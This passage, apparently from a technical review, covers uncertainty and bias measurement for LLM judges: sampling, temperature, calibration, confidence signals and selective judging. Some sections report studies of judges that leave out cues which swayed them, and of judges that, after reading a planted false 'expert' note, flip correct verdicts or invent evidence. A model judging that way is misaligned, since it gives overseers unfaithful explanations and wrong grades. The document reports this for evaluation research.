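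However, Temkit grouped the items by the same baseline runs used in the bias score, so part of the difference may come from chance. This is a bigger problem for Temkit's correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift regardless of direction. On an item with a propensity of 50%, two sets of ten runs differ by 18 points on average even if history has no effect.

The judge's most common verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. On close items, the majority of ten runs can change by chance, and there is no repeat baseline to measure how often this happens. But the baseline verdicts varied in only about one comparison in eight, so chance probably explains less than half of the changes. About 7% of the responses also contained no clear yes or no. Depending on how one fills these in, the overall standardised effect of −0.17 could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32.

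For repeated sampling, it is safest to start every run in a new conversation, because earlier verdicts in a shared conversation may change the propensity that later ones are supposed to measure.

### What temperature does to the estimate

Lowering the temperature makes repeated verdicts agree more, but it doesn't make an evaluation more precise the way averaging does. Suppose a judge's propensities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Miller's calculations, a single verdict then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 is run-to-run variation. Averaging four runs per item halves the total variance. At temperature 0, the run-to-run variation disappears, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and repeating the runs no longer reduces it.

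A low temperature can also make verdicts depend more on the exact wording of the prompt. Suppose the log-odds of option A are 0.5 with one wording and −0.5 with another. At temperature 1, the judge picks A 62% of the time with the first wording and 38% with the second. At temperature 0.2, those rates become 92% and 8%. Lowering the temperature therefore makes repeated runs of the same prompt more consistent while increasing disagreement between the two prompts.

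Feng and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 items with 48 wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but their corrected measure of variation between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A researcher who checked only whether the verdicts were repeatable would have thought the judge had become more reliable.

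Raising the temperature can help detect hidden shifts. For a judge that answers directly, temperature 2 halves the log-odds, so propensities of 99.9% and 99% become 96.9% and 90.9%. Detecting the change then takes about 240 runs per condition instead of 1,060. The researcher can multiply the measured log-odds by 2 to recover the values at temperature 1. This method works only if the API samples from the full list of tokens and the judge still returns a valid label. It doesn't work for judges that reason before answering.

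It is unclear how temperature affects the bias in AMEL. For GPT-4.1 nano on code items after mostly "no" answers, the average score was −0.28 at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7, and −0.11 at temperature 1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

If a company fixes the temperature, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, a researcher can still estimate the judge's propensity to give each verdict at that setting, which is what matters to anyone using the judge through the API. But the researcher can't convert that estimate to another temperature, or raise the temperature to make rare verdicts more common. If nearly every item gets the same verdict in all runs, the best option is to add pairs of answers that are closer in quality.

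### Agreement and correctness

Agreement between runs measures how stable a verdict is, and how well this predicts correctness depends on the judge and the task. Radharapu and colleagues measured agreement over ten runs at temperature 0.7 on tasks other than JudgeBench. For the same Qwen judge as before, the expected calibration error was 0.035 on RewardBench but 0.290 on a set of mathematics problems. The judge was right on about 96% of the mathematics problems, so its runs must have agreed much less often than its accuracy would suggest. On human preferences, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters had a calibration error of 0.310 for the opposite reason: its runs agreed too often, given that it picked the preferred answer only about 60% of the time.

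Radharapu and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of runs. For most judges, calibration was worst at temperature 0, where even wrong verdicts rarely change, and best at about 0.7. It was also best with about ten runs, and the judges tended to become overconfident with more. The reason is unclear, since more runs should give a more accurate estimate of a judge's propensity to give a verdict. However, a more accurate estimate of that propensity need not be a better measure of whether the verdict is correct.

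A researcher who knows the answers to some items can correct for this by checking how often the judge is right at each level of agreement. If verdicts with 8 out of 10 votes are right 65% of the time, 65% is a better estimate of their accuracy than 80%. The researcher has to repeat this check for each new judge or kind of item.

A judge can return the same wrong verdict every time, so agreement across repeated samples doesn't show that the verdict is correct. In AMEL, the judges' baseline verdicts were unanimous in 79% of the comparisons involving items that Temkit had designed to be ambiguous, even though either answer was defensible.

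The objection matters less when testing a cue, because a change in how likely the judge is to give a verdict is a bias whether or not its most common verdict is right. But if the judge picks the wrong answer in every run under both conditions, repeated sampling can miss a shift in its log-odds.

Repeating a prompt also can't reveal a bias that is present in every run. Feng and colleagues describe two judges that each pick A half the time across many wordings of a prompt. The first picks at random whatever the wording, while the second always picks A with half of the wordings and always B with the others. If a researcher repeats a single prompt, the second judge looks perfectly certain, although a different wording could reverse its verdict.

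## What the judge says about its own confidence and reasons

Estimating a judge's propensity takes many calls, while asking for its confidence adds only a few tokens to a call the researcher is already making. Most judges also write out their reasoning before the verdict, so collecting it usually requires no extra output. Researchers therefore often use a judge's stated confidence and reasoning as a substitute for token probabilities.

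### Two ways to ask

A researcher can ask the judge for its confidence in its verdict, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, or for the probability that answer A is better. A judge that picks B with 70% confidence should put the probability that A is better at 30%. The probability is more useful for bias tests because it refers to A whichever answer the judge picks. Suppose a fake citation changes a judge's verdict from A with 60% confidence to B with 60% confidence. The confidence is unchanged, but the probability that A is better has fallen from 60% to 40%.

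The position of the confidence question in the prompt may also matter. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked for the verdict first, then a number from 0 to 100, then an explanation. Unless the model reasons before it answers, that number can't take the explanation into account. Radharapu and colleagues had their judges reason first, then give the verdict and the number. They also told the judges to express any doubts while reasoning, and report that this improved calibration.

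### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. They compared stated confidence with agreement among ten runs and, for some models, with token probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for five of the models.

| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
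|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.180 | 0.345 | Not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 0.310 | 0.151 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

Most of the judges were overconfident by every measure. Stated confidence had a lower error than agreement between repeated runs for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4's ten runs, for example, almost always agreed, which suggested near certainty, but the judge was right 64% of the time.

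The lowest accuracies are hard to explain. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, but Mistral-Nemo scored 20%. Perhaps a pair counted as right only if the judge picked the better answer in both orders. Under that rule, guessing would score 25%, and always picking whichever answer came first would score zero. Tian and colleagues do not describe such a rule, but if they used one, they compared confidence in a single verdict with the chance that two verdicts are both right, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

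Radharapu and colleagues added a third kind of confidence. They used 4,000 pairs with known answers to train a linear probe for each judge, which is a simple formula that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The probe requires the model's weights, so it can't be used with verdict-only access, but it gives a standard for comparison. The table shows two of their judges, one of them a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained for judging.

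| Judge | Test set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| Llama 8B, trained for judging | JudgeBench | 55% | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Llama 8B, trained for judging | RewardBench | 84% | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.190 |

The Llama judge's stated confidence appears very poorly calibrated on JudgeBench and almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench. If the judge was overconfident at every level on JudgeBench, its average stated confidence there was about 81%, compared with about 84% on RewardBench. The judge stated nearly the same confidence on both sets, and this happened to match its accuracy on RewardBench, the easier set. Radharapu and colleagues likewise attribute the good results on RewardBench to the judges' high accuracy.

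Stated confidence did less well at identifying errors. Across seven judges on JudgeBench, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.69. The probes had much lower calibration error, but their AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.52 to 0.71.

### Why stated confidence sometimes beats logprobs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied judges that pick the best of several answers to a prompt. For 490 pairs of answers, A and B, Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that A was better, and separately read the judge's token probabilities for "A" and "B". The table groups the pairs by each kind of probability and compares each group's average probability with how often A was better according to the benchmark's reference scores.

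| Range | Average stated probability | A was better | Average token probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

With the five ranges weighted equally, the mean error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Weighting the ranges by their number of pairs would probably make the token probabilities look worse, because most of them were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where their errors were 0.29 and 0.37. Stated probabilities could also be far off. When the judge put A's chances at about 69%, A was better less than half the time.

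Landesberg's explanation is that a judge told to answer only "A" or "B" puts nearly all the probability on one letter, even when that letter is wrong, while asking for a probability makes the judge take its uncertainty into account.

Qi and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they measured ranking, whereas Landesberg measured calibration. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were better than its stated confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on three of the four company tasks where they compared the two. On one task, which checked whether skills were relevant, AUROC was 0.84 for token probabilities and 0.61 for stated confidence. Token probabilities can be far too extreme and still put the verdicts in a useful order. Stated confidence tends to be moderate but to vary little between right and wrong verdicts.

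Some models hardly vary their stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, trivia questions and a confidence percentage for each answer. It gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57% correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for an uncertainty measure based on its first-token probabilities and 0.81 for a linear probe. Cacioli concludes that the model contains information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The model was answering questions, not judging, but a judge with the same problem could still write 95% after a large internal shift.

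Asking the judge for a range around each score can help. Landesberg had a judge score answers and give a 95% interval for each score. The intervals were too narrow, since only 74% of them contained the reference score. Wider intervals still indicated the prompts where the judge made its worst choices, about as well as the spread of five repeated scores did.

### Recalibration on a new task

If a judge says 90% when it is right 70% of the time, a researcher can learn a correction from items with known answers. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated confidence s by a constant T, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b:

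corrected log-odds = a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. With T = 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such corrections carry over to other tasks. On eight tasks, including mathematics, code and summaries, judges stated the probability that an answer was correct. The main experiment used eight small judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters and every ordered pair of tasks, for a total of 448 transfers. For each transfer, they fitted the correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 from another. The Brier score averaged 0.414 before correction.

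| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

These improvements are less impressive than they look, because a judge that wrote 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. The uncorrected numbers scored worse than that, and the best correction only brought them to about 0.243. Much of the gain may come from pulling extreme numbers towards 50%.

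Corrections fitted on another task did more harm to stronger judges. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made results worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an initial Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling from another task raised that score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 labelled items from the new task lowered the score by the same amount. The test sets were small, and Claude was the only frontier model tested.

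The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two tasks doesn't reliably predict whether a correction will transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. Recalibration can't improve AUROC, because both methods keep the confidences in the same order as long as a is positive.

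### Good calibration does not show that confidence follows a cue

Adding a cue changes the prompts, much as a new task does, so a judge's stated confidence may be calibrated without the cue but not with it. Even if it is calibrated in both conditions, it may not respond to the cue.

Suppose a judge always states 80% confidence and is right on 80% of pairs. A researcher then adds a fake citation to the better answer in half of the pairs and to the worse answer in the other half. The judge favors cited answers, so it is now right 95% of the time when the better answer has the citation and 65% of the time when the worse one does. Overall accuracy still matches the stated 80%, so the ECE is zero with and without citations. Yet the citation has raised the chance of picking the cited answer by 15 percentage points in both halves.

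The cue can also distort the judge's stated confidence. A judge that takes the fake citation as support might state 95% confidence in the cited answer even if it picks that answer in only 60% of repeated runs. A remark that experts disagree on the question might lower the stated confidence without changing how often the judge picks either answer. The change in stated confidence is therefore an effect of the cue, but it may differ from the change in propensity in size or even direction.

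Few experiments have measured stated confidence on the same items with and without a cue. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did so with news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy. The comments had no label in one condition and, in the other four, a label attributing them to a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each comment's logical accuracy and their confidence in that rating, both from 1 to 5.

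The labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, although no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They had no significant effect on stated confidence. This is weak evidence that confidence does not respond to labels, because the labels barely changed the ratings either. Confidence was also about equally high for sound and flawed comments, so it may have had little room to vary.

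The 505 people who did the same task provide a stronger example. They rated flawed comments 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when the comments were labeled as human-written. Their stated confidence was similarly high in all conditions, so it gave little sign that the label had shifted their ratings by almost a full point.

Rounding can hide small shifts in a judge's stated confidence. Landesberg's main judge used only about 20 different values when it scored answers from 0 to 100. If a judge reports its confidence just as coarsely, a cue that lowers that confidence from 95% to 93% may not change the number it writes.

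A researcher can test whether stated confidence is a usable substitute for repeated verdicts with a particular judge and cue. The test needs some items on which the cue clearly shifts the repeated verdicts. If the cue moves the stated probability of A in the same direction on those items, and by more than a neutral control does, stated confidence may be useful on other items. The repeated verdicts should come from separate calls without the confidence question, since asking it may change the verdict.

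### VERDI: looking for contradictions in the reasoning

Qi and colleagues designed VERDI to estimate the confidence of judges that check claims against evidence. It uses reasoning the judge has already written, so it needs no extra calls. On the public tests, logprobs helped little because 99.4% to 100% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdict probabilities were above 0.999.

The prompt tells the judge to list the claims in a text, check each one against a source and combine the results into a verdict. A program then calculates three signals:

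- Step-verdict alignment is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side. It is 1 if all claims get the same result and 0.5 if they are evenly split.
- The evidence grounding score is the share of the judge's quotations that really appear in the source, with longer quotations counting more. A quotation counts if at least 80% of its words match.

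Suppose a text makes three claims about a job applicant. The judge finds support in the applicant's CV for two of them but not the third, and answers "no" because the prompt says one unsupported claim is enough. The margin is 2/3. Only one of the three conclusions points to "no", so by the definition above the alignment is 1/3, although Qi and colleagues give 2/3 in a similar worked example. If two of three equally long quotations appear in the CV, the grounding score is also 2/3. The low alignment score is misleading here because the judge correctly followed a rule that lets one unsupported claim outweigh two supported ones.

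VERDI combines these signals with counts of words, hedges such as "partially", negations and quotations. A logistic regression learns a weight for each of the seven numbers, so the method needs items with known answers. The table shows AUROC on three public tests, where judges checked news summaries against articles, claims against Wikipedia and scientific claims against abstracts.

| Judge and method | News summaries | Wikipedia claims | Scientific claims |
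|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, token probabilities | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On three of the company's tasks, VERDI flagged 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts for human review, and these included 71% to 88% of the errors.

It is less clear whether VERDI detects contradictions. On the Wikipedia claims, alignment alone had an AUROC of only 0.53, while the number of negations alone reached 0.72, nearly as high as the full method. This may be because negations are more common with one of the two verdicts and the judge makes more mistakes when it gives that verdict. The weights also transferred poorly between some tasks. With weights from the company's own data, AUROC on news summaries was 0.52.

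Many errors leave no contradiction to find. In 59% of the errors on Wikipedia claims, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the wrong verdict. A cue such as a fake citation could easily cause this kind of error. If it leads the judge to write a coherent argument for the cited answer, all three signals can stay high. VERDI also doesn't apply to pairwise judging. Adding its step-by-step checks to an existing prompt can change the judge, so that a researcher is no longer measuring the original one. On the skill relevance task, the checks raised accuracy from 79% to 89%.

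### Labels that the explanations never mention

A simpler use of the judge's text is to check whether it mentions the cue, such as a citation. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) shows that a cue may have influenced the judge even when the text doesn't mention it.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, at temperature 0. A sentence after each answer attributed it to a year (1950 or 2025) or a source (a human, an expert, an LLM or unknown). Each model then judged the pairs again with the two labels swapped, and the measure was the change in how often it picked the first answer.

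| Judge | Material | Labels | First answer chosen | With labels swapped | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Questions | 2025, 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | Human, LLM | 83% | 61% | 22 points |
| GPT-4o | Questions | Expert, unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | 2025, 1950 | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Not one explanation in any condition mentioned a label. The judges wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

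The experiment has no repeat baseline, but these are directed shifts, so they need only a significance test. The 30-point shift passes McNemar's test however the individual flips were distributed, with a p-value of about 0.002 at worst. But seven of the study's 17 shifts are 5 points or less, and with 100 pairs, a shift that small can't reach a p-value of 0.05 even if every flip goes the same way. The evidence for a strong preference for recent and expert answers is therefore much better than the evidence for the full ranking Marioriyad and colleagues propose, in which experts come first, then humans, LLMs and unknown sources.

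The prompt also made it likely that the explanation would leave out what influenced the verdict. It asked for the verdict first and then for a brief reason why the chosen response was better. If a model doesn't reason beforehand, it explains its choice only after making it, so the explanation can't have contributed to the verdict. Asking why a response was better also invites comments on its content. The study shows that explanations written after the verdict can omit an important influence, but it doesn't show how often reasoning written before the verdict does.

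### When the reasoning does mention the cue

Judges sometimes do write about a cue. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and query databases to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's earlier one. With the note, up to 40% of initially correct verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the task. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces run-to-run variation but doesn't eliminate it, so the note may not have caused every flip.

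A separate LLM compared the judge's behaviour with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful flips by two Claude judges, the judge investigated, wrote the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely and still gave the agent a failing grade. In other flips, the judge invented evidence or stopped investigating too early. Smaller judges did this more often.

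Unlike the labels in *The Silent Judge*, Brown and colleagues' note stated what the verdict should be. Their judges also investigated before deciding, which the judges in *The Silent Judge* did not. An expert's review is also some reason to favor a verdict, so a judge can mention the note as a legitimate argument, whereas a label such as "written in 2025" is harder to defend. The two studies can't show which of these differences matters most.

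### What silence proves

A judge that doesn't mention a cue may still have been influenced by it, and the omission doesn't prove that the judge concealed that influence. The cue may have changed which merits and faults the judge noticed. For example, a judge might find an answer clearer after reading that an expert wrote it, and describe only the clarity. In the formula from the first section, the cue changes P(r), the probability of each line of reasoning, without appearing in any of them. The same caution applies to any experiment that searches a judge's reasoning for a cue, including those that tell judges the consequences of their verdicts.

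A judge's explanation can mention a citation that had no effect on the verdict. The judge may describe the citation, dismiss it and return the verdict it would have returned anyway. Even a judge that writes "I defer to the expert" might have reached the same verdict without the expert's note, so testing the note's effect requires runs without it.

If repeated verdicts shift with a cue that the explanations never mention, the explanations are incomplete. But the shift doesn't show which individual verdicts the cue changed. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time with one set of labels and 42% with the other, but many of its choices may have been the same in both conditions. For those pairs, an explanation that omitted the label may have been accurate.

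The judge's written reasoning is more useful when compared with and without the fake citation. A researcher can collect several runs in each condition, remove any mention of the citation, and have someone who doesn't know which condition each text came from count how many texts criticise the better answer's accuracy. If that share rises from 10% without the citation to 40% with it, the citation has changed the judge's reasoning, even if the judge never mentions it and its most common verdict stays the same.

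## Agreement across prompts and across judges

Resending one prompt shows only how much a judge's verdict varies from run to run. To test whether the verdict depends on the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the model doing the judging, a researcher can change one of these between calls and count how often the verdict stays the same. Many evaluation methods treat that agreement as a measure of confidence.

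| What changes between calls | What disagreement can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run-to-run variation | Any effect of the prompt or the choice of judge |
| Wording of the prompt | Dependence on the wording | A bias present under every wording |
| Order of the answers | Position bias | A bias that moves with the answer, such as one towards citations |
| Example verdicts in the prompt | Dependence on the examples | A bias present with every set of examples |
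| The judge model | Differences between models | A bias that the models share |

### Rewording the prompt

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) compared the effect of rewording a judge's instructions with the effect of rerunning them unchanged. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark under eight versions of the instructions, and ran each version twice at temperature 0. Rerunning the default version changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. In another version, Yorke asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher when switching to this version than when rerunning.

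Smaller changes to the prompt usually matter less. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen3.5 judge classified 300 conversations with two prompts that differed mainly in output format and in whether they told the judge to reason first. The two prompts produced the same verdict on 92% of the conversations, whereas the judge's agreement with other judge models ranged from 77% to 90%. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and compared each judge's agreement with itself when the prompt was reworded and when the same prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by 0.057 or less on the others.

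High agreement across wordings can also mean that the judge is ignoring the instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criterion for answers in 1,000 health conversations. The verdicts should have reversed too, but they did for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A test of rewording should therefore include at least one change that ought to alter the verdict, like the lenient safety policy that Weng and colleagues used.

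### Both answer orders

In pairwise judging, a researcher can show each pair in both orders and trust the verdict more if the judge picks the same answer twice. This takes two calls and no token probabilities. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared it with a method that does use token probabilities. If p₁ is the probability of answer A when A comes first and p₂ is its probability when A comes second, the method averages them and calculates the entropy of the average:

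p̄ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The uncertainty s is zero when p̄ is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.69, when p̄ is 0.5. A judge that always picks the first answer has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so p̄ is 0.5 and s is at its maximum, even though resending either prompt would return the same verdict every time.

The table shows how well four signals separated right verdicts from wrong ones, for four open-weight judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of human preferences.

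| Signal | Needs token probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.45–0.50 |
| Agreement between the two orders | No | 0.66–0.77 |
| Token probability in one order | Yes | 0.66–0.80 |
| Averaged probability from both orders | Yes | 0.69–0.82 |

Agreement between the orders was far better than stated confidence, which was no better than chance. Agreement is coarser than the averaged probability, p̄, because it has only two values. A researcher who can see only the verdicts could get closer to p̄ by sampling several verdicts in each order.

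### Simulated annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, vary the examples in the judge's prompt. They simulate about five annotators by giving the same judge a different set of example verdicts for each, typically five verdicts from one person. The confidence in the judge's answer is its average token probability across these prompts. With GPT-4-turbo on a set of chat answers, this method reduced expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723.

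Much of this gain remained when Jung and colleagues assigned the example verdicts at random, so that part did not come from imitating people. The calibration error was still only 0.113, and AUROC was 0.705. On a set of summaries, however, random verdicts barely improved AUROC, while real ones raised it from 0.731 to 0.755.

A researcher without token probabilities can count the simulated annotators' votes instead. Badshah and colleagues tested this on two of their judges. In five of six comparisons, counting the votes of five simulated annotators gave a lower AUROC than checking whether the judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders, even though it took more calls.

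### The confusion-matrix method

An earlier method tried to talk the judge out of its verdict. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start by asking the judge to write one assessment for each of the n possible verdicts, arguing each time that this verdict is correct. They then put each assessment into a new prompt as if the judge had reached it by itself, and record the token probability of every verdict. This gives an n × n matrix in which p_ij is the probability of verdict i after an argument for verdict j. The score for verdict i is the average of its row:

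u_i = (1/n) Σ_j p_ij

The method labels a verdict "low uncertainty" if it is the only one whose score exceeds a threshold and it matches the judge's original choice. Suppose there are two verdicts and the threshold is 0.8. If the probability of "correct" is 0.98 after an argument for "correct" and 0.85 after an argument for "incorrect", its score is the average, 0.915, which exceeds the threshold. If the second probability is 0.10, the judge's verdict depends on which argument it reads, and the score is 0.54, which is below the threshold.

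Despite the name "black-box", the method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work when the API returns only a verdict. It also needs many prompts: for a five-point scale, 5 for the assessments and 25 for the matrix.

The results varied widely. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3 70B was right on 91% of the low-uncertainty verdicts and 50% of the others. On news summaries, the same judge was right on 26% and 24%, respectively. In one dataset of graded answers, every low-uncertainty verdict was right, but fewer than 10% of verdicts were low-uncertainty. Wagner and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset and model, which may make the method look better than it would on new data.

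A version for verdict-only access could show the judge an argument for each side and check whether its verdict changes. This would measure how easily arguments change the verdict, which may differ from how often it changes without them.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

Selective judging uses a judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and sends the other items to a stronger judge or a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, the researcher first chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and then uses items with human labels to find the lowest threshold that meets the target with high probability.

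Agreement with people may be higher on the labelled sample than on future items by chance, so the method requires a safety margin. On a set of chat comparisons, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. A cascade that tried cheaper judges first and passed uncertain items to stronger ones gave a verdict on 63% of items. It reached the target of 85% agreement in 91% of random splits of the data, just above the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4 with a threshold set without the margin reached the target in only 54% of splits.

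Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the idea to judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is true. If a judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web, shows it the results and asks again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. Let R be the true error rate among accepted verdicts, α the highest acceptable error rate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The goal is

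P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

For each pair of thresholds, one before the search and one after, the researcher counts the accepted verdicts in the labelled sample and the errors among them. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns these counts into an upper limit on R. The researcher then picks the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the limit below α. With α and δ both at 5%, the sample needs at least 59 accepted verdicts if none is wrong, or 93 if one is.

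The guarantee assumes that the labelled items and the new items are independent draws from the same source. Strictly, it also applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, but the search tests many pairs of thresholds on the same labels. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that corrects for this. The main experiments used the ordinary search, and the average error rate stayed at or below the target for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

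Meeting the target often meant giving few verdicts. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from the same model, it accepted the following shares:

| Questions | 5% error target | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 12% | 63% | 100% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0% | 4% | 74% |

On a third set, made of real search queries, web search raised the share of items the judge accepted at the 20% target from 7% to 82%. More labels also raised the share. On HotpotQA with a 15% target, the judge accepted 25% of items with 200 labels and 49% with 1,000.

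The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which another LLM produced by comparing the answers with reference answers. The error rate therefore measures disagreement with that LLM. When exact text matching determined correctness instead, Qwen3-14B's accepted share on the search queries fell from 56% to zero at the 15% target.

Badshah and colleagues calculate uncertainty from token probabilities and leave judges that don't provide them to future work. However, the guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, and a poor score only reduces the number of accepted verdicts. If the API returns only verdicts, the score could be the share of ten runs that agree, or whether the verdicts agree when the answer order is swapped. The researcher would need to collect the score in the same way for labelled and new items, and repeat the calibration if the company changes the model.

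Even about 100 labels can be useful. Li and colleagues used the typed decision model Jev as a first judge and passed uncertain pairs to GPT-6 Astra. Adding a safety margin to the threshold reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to 5%. On two new tasks, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but Jev had to pass 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra.

A cue such as a fake citation can invalidate the guarantee. If none of the labelled items contains one, their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate on items that do, and a citation that makes the judge confident in the wrong answer will get that verdict accepted. Li and colleagues found that Jev's confidence was worse at identifying errors when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style (AUROC 0.76) than when the styles matched (0.84). Selective judging can still help reveal a hidden shift, because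 if the judge gives no verdict more often with the citation than with a neutral control, the citation has changed its confidence.

### How correlation limits a majority vote

Agreement between votes is weaker evidence that a verdict is right when the votes tend to be wrong on the same items. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by sampling each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation between votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Extra votes therefore added little. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

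Yang and colleagues predict a jury's accuracy by assigning each item its own probability q that a vote is correct. They assume q follows a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's accuracy p and whose spread depends on the correlation ρ. With three votes, the majority is correct on an item with probability 3q² − 2q³.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.7. The average of q² is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.752, and the average of q³ works out at 0.7255. The majority is then right with probability

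3 × 0.752 − 2 × 0.7255 = 0.805

Three votes improve the accuracy from 80% to only 80.5%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Correlation between votes | One vote | Three votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

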